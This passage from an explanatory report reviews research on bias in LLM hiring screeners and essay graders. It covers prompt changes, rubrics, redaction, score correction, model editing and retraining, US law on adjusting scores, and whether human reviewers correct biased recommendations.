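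The fairness line seems to have made hiring decisions more biased. In the test with men's and women's names, adding it lowered the p-value in five of six models. For GPT-3.5, the p-value fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The number of requests stayed the same, so the gap between men and women probably widened, although a change in the overall hiring rate could also have made the gap easier to detect. Perhaps the mention of diversity made the models more likely to choose women, whom they already favored.

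These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one to five models under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers then gave the models a more direct instruction, to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

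That instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a 0.07 reduction to a 0.02 increase. It may have removed as much as two-fifths of the gap, but very probably not most of it. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

Telling a model to ignore an applicant's name leaves the name in the prompt, where it can still affect the probability of each score. Such instructions sometimes help, as they did when Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary. An instruction is easy to add, but without testing it, an employer has no reason to believe it has removed the bias.

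### Asking for reasons before the score

Asking for an explanation can change a score if the explanation comes first, because the model then generates the score from text that includes the explanation. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' prompt, the scores came first, so the written explanations couldn't have influenced them.

Gerszberg and colleagues also tested asking the models to give reasons for their decisions, but this didn't reliably reduce gender bias either. It did reduce hiring, by 15% in the test with men's and women's names and by 26% in the test with pronouns. When the prompt also contained the fairness line, asking for reasons cut hiring by 40% and 34%, respectively. An employer who added this request to make screening fairer could end up rejecting many more applicants of every gender.

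*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested the effect of asking 18 models for two or three sentences of explanation before their verdict. When the models compared two résumés, the average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-placed groups rose from 6.5 percentage points without the explanation to 7.2 with it. Some models became fairer and others less fair.

Many newer models reason at length before answering, which is different from giving a short explanation on request. This reasoning nearly removed the slight advantage for Black names in Vohra and Ravikiran's small rerun. Employers who can switch reasoning on or off should test both settings.

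### Replacing an overall impression with narrow questions

A question such as "How good is this applicant?" doesn't specify what should count or how much, which can produce a bias that average scores don't reveal. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), demographic details had no significant effect on a model's average scores, but the same experience or skills could count for more in one group than in another. These differences were smaller than the effects of the qualifications themselves.

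An employer can prevent this by choosing the questions and their weights in advance. The model answers each question, and ordinary software combines the answers:

score = (Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) / (Σ *w*ᵢ)

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the applicant meets requirement *i* and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the requirement's weight. Suppose the bus company gives three years' payroll experience a weight of 3, the bookkeeping certificate 2 and Sage 1. Ruth Hale, who has used Xero instead of Sage, scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the company decides beforehand that another payroll program earns half credit, she scores 5.5/6, or 0.92. The company uses the same weights for everyone, and a recruiter can see where she lost marks.

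Checklists and detailed rubrics make scores more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI answers to biomedical research questions, replaced general ratings with a checklist for each question, fixed before grading began. The correlation between different models' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model set-ups wrote and graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. With a detailed rubric, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. The graders did not favour their own answers, and they did not reward length once the researchers compared answers across writers.

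Hiring results are similar. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), every model reliably noticed added qualifications when the rubric included specific questions about them. But none of these results compares groups of people, and models that agree can all be unfair in the same way. If the bus company asks whether an applicant has worked without a break, every model may answer correctly and still mark down parents who took time off to raise children.

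*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, reports that small changes in the wording or order of a rubric's questions can also shift a model's verdicts. The user should therefore finalize the rubric before scoring anyone and use the same version for every applicant or student.

Narrow questions suit essays less well. A model can reliably tell whether a paragraph names a cause of the First World War, but deciding whether the paragraph explains how that cause led to war takes judgement, which style can influence. Marking each trait separately can even hurt weaker writers of English, because models often mark grammar and conventions more harshly than human markers do, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026). A history teacher who doesn't mean to test grammar should leave it out of the rubric.

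### Choosing the scored examples

Scored examples show a model how strictly to apply the rubric. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, models that received only a rubric marked more strictly than the teaching assistants. Examples alone worked for simple questions but not for open-ended ones, where a few examples can't cover the variety of possible answers. Providing both the rubric and examples gave the best results.

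Scored examples in the prompt should cover the whole scale. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) tested Llama models on answers from short structured interviews. For one question, adding a low-scoring, a middle-scoring and a high-scoring example raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.215 to 0.363, which is still low. Examples from only one end of the scale worked less well. With four or more examples, the models' scores drifted towards the score of the last example, so the order of even a well-chosen set can change the results.

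Adding examples to a prompt can also move a bias from one group to another. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) asked models to label 153 students' learning preferences from their conversations with a chatbot. Without examples, GPT-4o correctly identified 89% of the students whom a questionnaire had classed as "reflective" and 29% of those classed as "active". With 60 labelled examples, the figures were 41% and 69%. The study used older models and did not involve grading.

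On another label, examples made an existing bias worse. About three-quarters of the students were "sensing" and the rest "intuitive". GPT-4o recognised 11 of the 39 intuitive students without examples and none with them. Because it labelled more sensing students correctly, its overall accuracy still rose from 70% to 73%, so a teacher who checked only that figure would have thought the examples helped.

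In grading, the examples also reflect the habits of the people who marked them. Suppose a teacher chooses two history paragraphs, one scored 2 and the other 6. The first has a thin argument and many grammar mistakes, while the second is well argued and polished. The model can't tell whether the argument or the grammar led to the low score. If the marker took points off for grammar, the examples pass that habit on to the model, even if the rubric says to ignore grammar.

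A better set would include a polished paragraph with a weak argument and a clumsy one with a strong argument. Showing both styles at all three levels would take six examples, but using more than three made the interview scores worse. The teacher could use two prompts with three examples each, reverse the pairing of style and score in the second, and average the results. None of these studies tried that, so it would need testing too.

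### Removing names and other identifying details

Deleting a name works better than asking a model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced every name with a placeholder, the small advantage for women fell from 0.139 points to almost nothing in the four models they could analyse. This was inevitable because the name was the only sign of gender in those résumés, so without it the men's and women's versions were identical. Deleting names therefore removes any advantage they give as well as any disadvantage.

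The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, which labelled the applicant as a private person. A plainer label, such as "Applicant 17", might avoid this, but an employer should check for refusals before relying on redaction.

Redaction software also misses some details. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool that suggests the order in which Dutch academic hiring committees should read CVs. On 300 artificial CVs, the tool removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. A middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", stopped it from detecting the name. Fixing this fault raised the share of surnames removed from 92.3% to 96.6%, which left a surname in about ten CVs. Names had little effect on the tool's scores, however. Changing the name moved a score by about 0.6 points out of 100, and changing the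 phone number moved it by 0.5.

Even perfect name removal leaves other clues in a résumé. Suppose the company deletes Hale's name from hers. The résumé still says that she took an economics degree at a women's college in 1998 and worked as an accounts assistant at a haulage company until 2015. It also shows that she then had no job until 2022, when she became a wages clerk at the hospital, where she "helped ward managers sort out pay queries".

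| Detail | What it may reveal | What deleting it also removes |
|---|---|---|
| Women's college | Gender | Where she studied |
| Degree in 1998 | Age | How recent her education is |
| No job from 2015 to 2022 | Time spent caring for someone, which is more common among women | Whether her experience is continuous |
| "Helped ward managers sort out pay queries" | Possibly gender, through the choice of words | Evidence that she solves pay problems |

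The company can easily remove some of these clues. It can replace the college's name with "a university" and keep the economics degree. It can also replace the employment dates with durations, which hides the gap and keeps her four years of payroll experience, but then a recruiter can't see that the experience is current. Even without a graduation date, her 17 years at the haulage company suggest that she is over 40. Deleting the durations would hide her age better, but it would also remove the evidence that she has the three years of payroll experience the advert requires. With every clue removed, her résumé would list little more than a degree, a certificate and two job titles, which many weaker applicants could also have.

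### How much the remaining clues matter

Models and simpler programs can often infer an applicant's background from a résumé with no name. In the PNAS experiment, a program identified the intended gender 81% of the time. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity almost perfectly. The study removed the languages field last, after all the other clues were gone, so it didn't show whether deleting that field alone would hide ethnicity.

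Chen and Xiao's Australian résumés all had the same language entry, but the models still identified the applicant's background 76% of the time on average. When the models scored the résumés, any consistent effect of background was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A clue can therefore reveal someone's background without noticeably changing the score, so an employer should test whether a clue affects scores before deleting useful evidence to hide it.

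In other tests, the remaining clues did affect the results. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, when only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, even though no job required a particular language. When activities also differed, the ethnic gaps could partly reflect skill, since an activity such as a robotics club might suggest technical interest.

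Word choice is harder to remove than a hobby or a language because it runs through the whole document. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models rated hedged interview answers lower than confident versions of the same answers. If one group hedges more than another, deleting names won't prevent that penalty. Models in *Invisible Filters* (2025) gave anonymised interview transcripts from India lower scores than British ones, despite an instruction in the prompt not to speculate about identity. The transcripts came from different speakers, so differences in answer quality could explain part of the gap.

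Removing a student's name from an essay leaves the style, which is usually the main clue to who the writer is. A teacher can't remove the style without changing the essay, and if the course teaches writing, style is part of what the teacher means to grade.

### Rewriting documents into a standard form

An employer can put every application into the same form instead of deleting details one at a time. Nghiem and colleagues used a form that lists the applicant's education and then numbers each job and task, with a job title and dates. An application form can collect the information this way from the start. If applicants have already sent résumés, a model can rewrite them in this form, but the employer should remove the names first.

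Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* that deleting the name after a model has written a résumé can leave clues to gender in the wording. They had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 names for each profile, then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple program that looked at which words each résumé used could still tell whether the model had seen a man's or a woman's name. It was right 83% of the time for ChatGPT's résumés and 88% for Gemini's, compared with 50% for guessing.

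The models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, the gendered equivalents, and Gemini used *Profi*. The program could hardly distinguish German from Turkish names. Only the names in the profiles indicated gender, so removing them before writing would have kept gender from affecting the wording. The models also had to invent missing details, which probably allowed more such differences than a strict rewrite would.

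Putting all résumés into a standard form removes an advantage one applicant might get from better formatting, but the choice of form can still decide which applicant ranks higher. In Chen and Xiao's experiment on presentation, changing both résumés in a pair to the same new form often altered the result. Employers should try more than one form on the same applicants and have a recruiter review those whose results change.

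The rewrite must also keep the facts. Chen and Xiao used a program to check that each new version kept the required details and added no unsupported skills. The program rejected 5 of 510 versions. An employer can run the same kind of check on dates, qualifications and job titles. It is much harder to check whether "helped ward managers sort out pay queries" means the same as "resolved pay queries". The second phrase is more direct and may give Hale credit for work the managers did.

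The same problem is worse when a model rewrites an essay. A teacher could grade the standardised version for content and the original for language. But a model that tidies a student's sentences may also make the argument clearer, and the student would then get marks for the model's work.

Evidence from AI reviews of research papers suggests that a rewrite meant to standardise style would need to even out how confident the text sounds and, to a lesser extent, how native its English sounds. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 504 conference papers in confident and cautious versions, and in versions typical of native and non-native academic English. AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions, while native-like style had a smaller effect that varied between models. Rewording the reviewing prompt did not change the direction or significance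 of these effects.

The cautious versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident versions had about one. Removing hedges from every essay would reduce that difference, but a hedge can be part of the argument. A student who writes that an alliance "may have" made war more likely makes a weaker claim than one who writes that it did, and a history teacher might rightly prefer the weaker claim.

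### When these remedies are enough

Despite these failures, these remedies are worth trying before anything more elaborate because they are cheap and easy to reverse. At the price Anzenberg and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, testing 1,000 pairs of résumés with and without a new prompt would cost about $42. Applicants and teachers can also read a list of questions and object to any of them, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a model.

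A remedy can close the gap between groups by making the model reject nearly everyone, so the bus company should also compare the overall pass rate before and after the change, and check again that extra payroll experience raises the score.

After redaction, an audit that only swaps names will always pass, apart from random variation, because the scorer no longer sees the names. The company has to vary the clues that remain, such as a women's college, a career gap or the phrasing. Mohammadi and colleagues add that a scorer that never receives information about race or gender can't monitor its own results by group. Someone has to keep that information separately and compare it with the scores.

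These remedies may be all an employer needs for a first check of factual requirements. If the bus company asks only whether applicants have the certificate and three years' payroll experience, it can remove names and colleges, and a recruiter can check the model's answers against the original résumés. The remedies are also enough for a broader screener if tests on the remaining clues rule out any gap large enough to matter.

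Changes to the prompt or document are less likely to be enough for essays, or for judgements such as "strong communicator", because the clues to a person's background are mixed with the evidence the scorer needs. If a gap remains after these changes, the options left are to correct the scores afterwards, change the model (for example by editing its internal calculations) or have people make the judgement.

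## Reducing bias by correcting scores or changing the model

Instead of changing what the model reads, a user can correct its scores afterwards. If a model marks everyone about half a point below human markers, adding half a point to every score removes the difference on average. To work out how much to add, the user needs a sample that people have also marked:

corrected score = model score − average of (model − human) in the sample

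### Correcting a severity offset

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends this correction as a cheap alternative to retraining. The researchers had five downloadable models score nearly 40,000 essays from three public collections. They used a short prompt with only each trait's name and the scale, and a longer one with the full rubric. The table shows results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, on six traits, each scored from 1 to 5. A minus sign means that the model scored lower than the human markers.

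| Trait | Offset, short prompt | Offset, full rubric | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Language | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Content | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The model scored grammar and conventions (spelling, punctuation and the like) a full point lower than the human markers did, but was much closer to them on content. English learners wrote the essays that were scored for grammar and conventions. The researchers suggest that human markers forgive mistakes that leave the meaning clear, and expect less of learners. The prompt asked only for an "expert essay grader" and didn't mention that the writers were learners. Saying so might make the model less harsh, but the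 researchers didn't test this.

When the models scored several traits at once, their scores usually agreed better with human markers' scores if the prompt was short. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. For a single overall score, the full rubric worked better. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 and shrank its offset from −0.39 to −0.05 on a six-point scale. Because the prompt can change the offset this much, a teacher who rewrites the rubric has to measure the offset again.

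The study measured the offsets but did not test the correction. Its published averages allow a rough estimate, because quadratic weighted kappa also equals

κ = 2*r*σₘσₕ / (σₘ² + σₕ² + *d*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores, σₘ and σₕ are their standard deviations, and *d* is the offset. With the short prompt, setting *d* to zero raises kappa for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49. For content, it rises only from 0.39 to 0.40, because the offset was already small and the model mostly disagreed with people about which essays were better.

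A user can also stretch bunched scores until they vary as much as human scores, but that magnifies the model's random errors too. No shifting or stretching can raise kappa above *r*, which is about 0.50 for grammar and 0.42 for content.

### How many essays the correction needs

The average difference in a sample of *n* essays has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. If *s* is 1 point and the sample has 40 essays, the margin is 0.31 points. A model that averages 0.6 points too low in that sample probably has a true offset between 0.29 and 0.91 points. The model is clearly harsh, but the size of the right correction is still uncertain.

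Detecting a small offset requires marking far more essays. For an offset of 0.1, the margin falls to 0.1 when the sample reaches 385 essays, which gives the user only a 50% chance of detecting the offset. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 essays.

The researchers' own sample-size estimates look more encouraging. They began with five essays and added five at a time until the 95% interval for the offset excluded zero. For the English learners' essays, five were enough in most cases. For overall scores on the American school essays, half of the combinations of model and prompt needed ten or fewer, but the largest number needed was 1,460.

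These figures show how soon a user would notice an offset. Measuring it well enough to correct it takes more essays. The figures are a little low because the procedure tested for an offset repeatedly and stopped at the first positive result. With five essays, the interval excludes zero whenever the model marks all five too low or all five too high, which would happen about one time in sixteen even if the model had no offset.

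### Why one correction leaves the gap between groups

Suppose two groups of students write equally well, but a model marks group A 0.3 points too low and group B 0.7 points too low. If the groups are the same size, the model marks students 0.5 points too low on average, so the teacher adds 0.5 to every score. Group A is now 0.2 points too high and group B 0.2 points too low. The gap between the groups is still 0.4 points, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

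In hiring, the same correction often changes nothing. Adding half a point to every applicant's rating leaves the ranking unchanged and has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by half a point.

Closing the gap requires a different correction for each group, 0.3 points for A and 0.7 for B. To calculate and apply these corrections, graders need to know which group each student belongs to and have enough human marks from both groups. If the standard deviation is 1 point, they need about 100 human-marked essays per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 points.

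Correcting a score gap is also justified only if the gap is an error. Gayed sets this condition for correcting the lead that a fine-tuned scorer gave European-language writers, since some of that lead may reflect better essays. A group's offset is also an average, so a second-language writer whose English reads like a native speaker's would gain 0.7 points even though they may not have been marked down.

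### The American ban on adjusting scores by group

American employers may not correct scores this way for race or sex. Since 1991, § 2000e–2 of the U.S. Code has barred them from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The text makes no exception for correcting a measured bias. If an audit showed that the bus company's screener marked women 0.4 points too low, the company still couldn't add 0.4 to women's scores or set a cutoff of 5.6 for women and 6 for men.

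Before Congress settled the matter, the federal Labor and Justice Departments reached opposite conclusions about whether adjusting scores within racial groups was legal and fair, according to National Academies Press's *Issues in Equity and Law*.

The ban covers selecting or referring people for jobs and promotions, so it doesn't apply to a teacher's marks. It is part of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which defines an employer as one with at least fifteen employees. The ban doesn't mention age or disability. Adjusting scores may still be illegal where the ban doesn't apply, because other discrimination laws cover schools, age and disability.

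The section also doesn't define "employment related tests", so an employer could argue that a chatbot's rating of a résumé isn't one. That argument might not help much, because another part of the same section makes it unlawful for race or sex to be even one motivating factor in an employment practice, and adding points to an applicant's score because she is a woman would seem to violate that rule.

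### Corrections that leave part of the gap

Even where the law allows a correction, it may not equalise selection rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that estimates how many points protected attributes added to or took from each applicant's score. Correcting the scores with these estimates brought the groups' selection rates closer together but did not make them equal, because applicants' qualifications were correlated with group membership. Some of the remaining difference may be real and some may come from proxies, and the correction can't separate them. The estimates can also identify decisions that a person should review, without altering any scores.

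Employers who combine several tests can change how much each one counts. Campion reports that choosing the weights to reduce adverse impact usually helps only slightly and makes the combined score slightly worse at predicting job performance. This approach can also give the most weight to the least valid test, and weights that work for one set of applicants may not work for the next.

Campion is more hopeful about measuring something new. In a study Campion co-wrote, scoring applicants' past experience both improved the prediction of job performance and reduced adverse impact. This is a single result for a scorer trained on the task, but measuring something new avoids the problem of adjusting a score that lacks the necessary information.

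### Averaging several models

Another common suggestion is to use several models and average their scores. If each model's errors have standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*, the errors of the average of *k* models have standard deviation

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

With *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, averaging five models reduces this to 0.77. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.71, because the models share the rest of the error.

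Averaging several models' scores doesn't remove an offset that the models share. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, all five models scored lower on average than the human markers on every essay collection, with both prompts. With the short prompt, their offsets on the English learners' essays ranged from −0.66 to −1.57. The average of the five models' scores would be 1.14 points too low, which is worse than using Llama 3.1 70B alone.

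The same applies to bias against a group. All ten post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested penalised older applicants, so averaging them would keep the average penalty. A majority vote can even enlarge a shared bias. If five models each independently choose an older applicant over an equally good younger one 45% of the time, the older applicant wins the vote only 41% of the time, because voting removes much of the randomness that sometimes favoured that applicant.

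Combining models can help when their biases differ. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for AI-written summaries by having a large model vote with two small ones, which outvoted it. Users can't assume that models from different companies will have biases that offset each other, so the combined scorer needs its own bias test.

### Editing a model while it runs

Someone who has a model's weights can change the calculation that produces the scores. As a model reads a résumé, it turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer, or stage of processing. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of changes to these numbers. Adding that pattern makes the rest of the model treat the text as more typical of a man, and subtracting it makes the model treat the text as more typical of a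 woman.

Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They first ran each model on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that signalled different races and genders. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's. After scaling each number by how much it normally varies, they had a direction *u* of length 1 for race and another for gender. They also found the point *b* halfway between the two groups along each direction. Then, whenever the model read a résumé, their software replaced each activation *v* with

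*v*′ = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

This moves every résumé's activation to the halfway point along *u* and changes nothing else. For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 3. One copy of a résumé has a white name and the activation (4, 2), for which *v·u* is 4. The other has a Black name and the activation (2.2, −0.4), for which *v·u* is 1. After the edit, both activations become (3.4, 1.2), so the model can no longer distinguish the copies.

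The researchers tested the method on the four downloadable models that had become biased when the prompt included a company's details, even though they were told not to be biased. Editing the activations reduced the gaps from as much as 11 percentage points to less than 2.5 in every test, and usually to less than 1.

The researchers also tested the edit after replacing applicants' names with membership of an alumni group. Before the edit, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though its race direction came from entirely different texts. This suggests that the models were reacting at least partly to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

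The edit mostly did little harm to the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Neither measure shows whether the edited models still preferred the better applicants. A simpler edit, which set the component along *u* to zero instead of the halfway point, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

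The experiment covered only two races and two genders, not age or disability, and its real résumés were all from information technology. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

Later work suggests that a model can keep information about gender even after an edit changes its answers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of switching the gender represented in Llama 2 7B's activations. The researchers trained a simple program to recover the original gender from the activations. It was right 78% of the time on unedited activations, 89% to 99% of the time after older methods made the switch, and 63% of the time after a new method did. The new method also reduced the information the activations held about the person's profession.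 Karvonen and Marks's edit neutralises gender rather than switching it, so these figures don't measure how much information their edit leaves behind.

A difference inside a model doesn't always affect its decisions. In a hiring task in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), the internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The same signals could still produce a gap in hiring rates with a different prompt or cutoff, so developers have reason to look for them even when the outcomes look fair.

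Most employers and teachers can't use these methods. In the same experiments by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points once the prompt included Meta's company details. Only the developers of these models could apply the edit, because they keep the weights private.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning a model on human-scored examples requires either access to its weights or a service in which the developer trains the model and keeps the weights. Some methods make fine-tuning much cheaper by training only a small set of additional weights. Gayed's essay scorer used one of these methods.

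Fine-tuning can improve accuracy considerably. On the TOEFL essays, Gayed's scorer reached a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.39 in an earlier study that only prompted GPT-3, although GPT-3 was also a much older model. Gayed's scorer did about equally well on all eight essay topics, none of which it had seen in training, but its scores still differed by the writer's first language.

The human scores used for training must be free of the bias the user wants to remove. Otherwise the model will learn that bias, and its scores will look fair when compared with those of the same markers. An employer who fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions faces the same problem.

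Each group also needs enough examples. Of the 10,875 training essays that Badola and colleagues used at ETS, Asian American students wrote 452 and white students wrote 5,064. To try to make up the shortage, the researchers showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o real essays by students from one group, all with the same score, and asked for new essays in the same style that would earn that score. They then added the new essays for every group except white students and retrained a small essay scorer.

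The original scorer marked every group too high, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. After retraining with the artificial essays, its differences from human scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Retraining mostly corrected the scorer's general tendency to mark too high, including for white students, though the researchers present this as reducing bias. The groups had hardly differed to begin with. The gap between the most and least favoured groups was 0.03 before retraining and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards, depending on which artificial essays were used.

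The artificial essays also probably didn't work by capturing how each group writes. GPT-4o had to guess the group before writing, and the essays for which it guessed wrong gave the best overall agreement with human markers. Badola and colleagues can't explain the improvement. They also used the same 2,000 essays to choose each version of the scorer and to report its performance, so the reported results are somewhat better than they would be on new essays.

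Retraining can reduce one bias and create another. In tests by Bone and colleagues, post-training removed Granite 4's preference for white names but raised its penalty for older applicants from zero to 10 percentage points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models reacted little to an applicant's identity after pre-training alone but much more after post-training, when they favoured women and Black applicants and penalised disabled ones. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how unevenly the training data represents marginalised groups.

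Anyone who retrains a model to fix a racial gap should test it again for gender, age and disability bias, and for accuracy. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms build their own post-training data instead of all using the same public datasets, so that their models at least don't all reject the same people. Few employers have the data or staff to do that, and a firm's own data may reflect its recruiters' habits.

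### Why repair without retraining is hard

Suppose the bus company finds that an early graduation year lowers an applicant's rating by 0.4 points out of 10. It uses a commercial model, so it can't edit the activations or look inside the model for the cause. The model may be reacting to the year itself, or it may associate an early year with outdated skills. The company can delete the year, but the details that show payroll experience may still suggest the applicant's age, as on Ruth Hale's résumé.

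The company could try to measure how much of the penalty remains by comparing the model's ratings with a payroll manager's. But as with the essays, detecting a gap of 0.4 could take about 100 people in each age group, and perhaps only 50 of the company's 400 applicants are over 45. The manager may also prefer younger applicants, which would make the model look fair by comparison. If the penalty were for race or sex instead of age, the company couldn't legally add the lost points back, even if it knew exactly how many to add.

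Any correction the company did find could soon be out of date. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and the later GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black ones. A correction that exactly cancelled the older model's gap would have left the newer model favouring Black names by about 2.7 percentage points. Gayed also cites a study of essay scoring in which GPT-4's agreement with human markers fell between two dates, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model.

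A user who can't change a model can switch to another. The company could run the same paired audit on several models, discard any that can't distinguish strong applicants from weak ones, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. It should then test that model again on new résumés, because the smallest of several measured gaps is probably small partly by luck.

Another option is to use a model built for making decisions instead of writing text. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested one such model, JEV, on 572 CVs. JEV predicted outcomes about as well as leading general-purpose models, its results varied less between runs, and it cost as little as 1/67 as much. It still showed small demographic biases, particularly in response to names, and the researchers advise repeating the tests after every update.

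## Human review and legal duties

A user who can't remove a model's bias can have a person check its scores. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. But a check protects applicants only if the reviewer notices the model's errors and overrules them.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased model

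Wilson and colleagues tested this on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job. In three of the rounds, participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had scripted but presented as coming from an AI system.

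Participants had to choose three people, so they favoured either the white pair or the other pair. The table shows how often they favoured the white pair for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Favoured white applicants: the "AI" | Favoured white applicants: participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white applicants | 74% | 75% |
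| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference of their own, but they adopted the preference in the recommendations almost completely. The recommendations influenced even those who rated them as poor. Before choosing, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, of the kind used in workplace bias training. They seemed to pick about 13% more applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

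The task made it easy to follow the recommendations. The four main applicants were equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant passing over a better applicant. Each participant also saw only two biased sets of recommendations, too few to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore shows what may happen near a cutoff, where applicants are similar and a slight influence decides who gets the interview. It doesn't show that people would reject a clearly stronger applicant because a model recommended someone else.

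In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. According to the European Commission's summary, decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. The EU Policy Lab had reported earlier (2024) that participants largely ignored the advice, in line with their own preferences, such as trusting some nationalities more than others. The two accounts are compatible because people can follow fair and discriminatory advice equally often without following either very often.

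Better models may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is usually right. To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to the summary of the results in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

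Kaya and Bogers's own study is more encouraging. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a matching model (not a chatbot) listed 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could use or skip this list before searching the database themselves. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.70 for the model's top candidates, 0.81 for people contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 for people contacted by recruiters who used it.

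The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job looked, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed. Like any comparison of selection rates, the ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. Still, the recruiters improved on the model's list. The ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they contacted from it and 0.88 among those they found afterwards, possibly because they had to look for people themselves instead of approving or rejecting a model's verdict.

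In grading, the best evidence comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five-part answer, with each part labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The answer deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. The researchers said that the 5 came either from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

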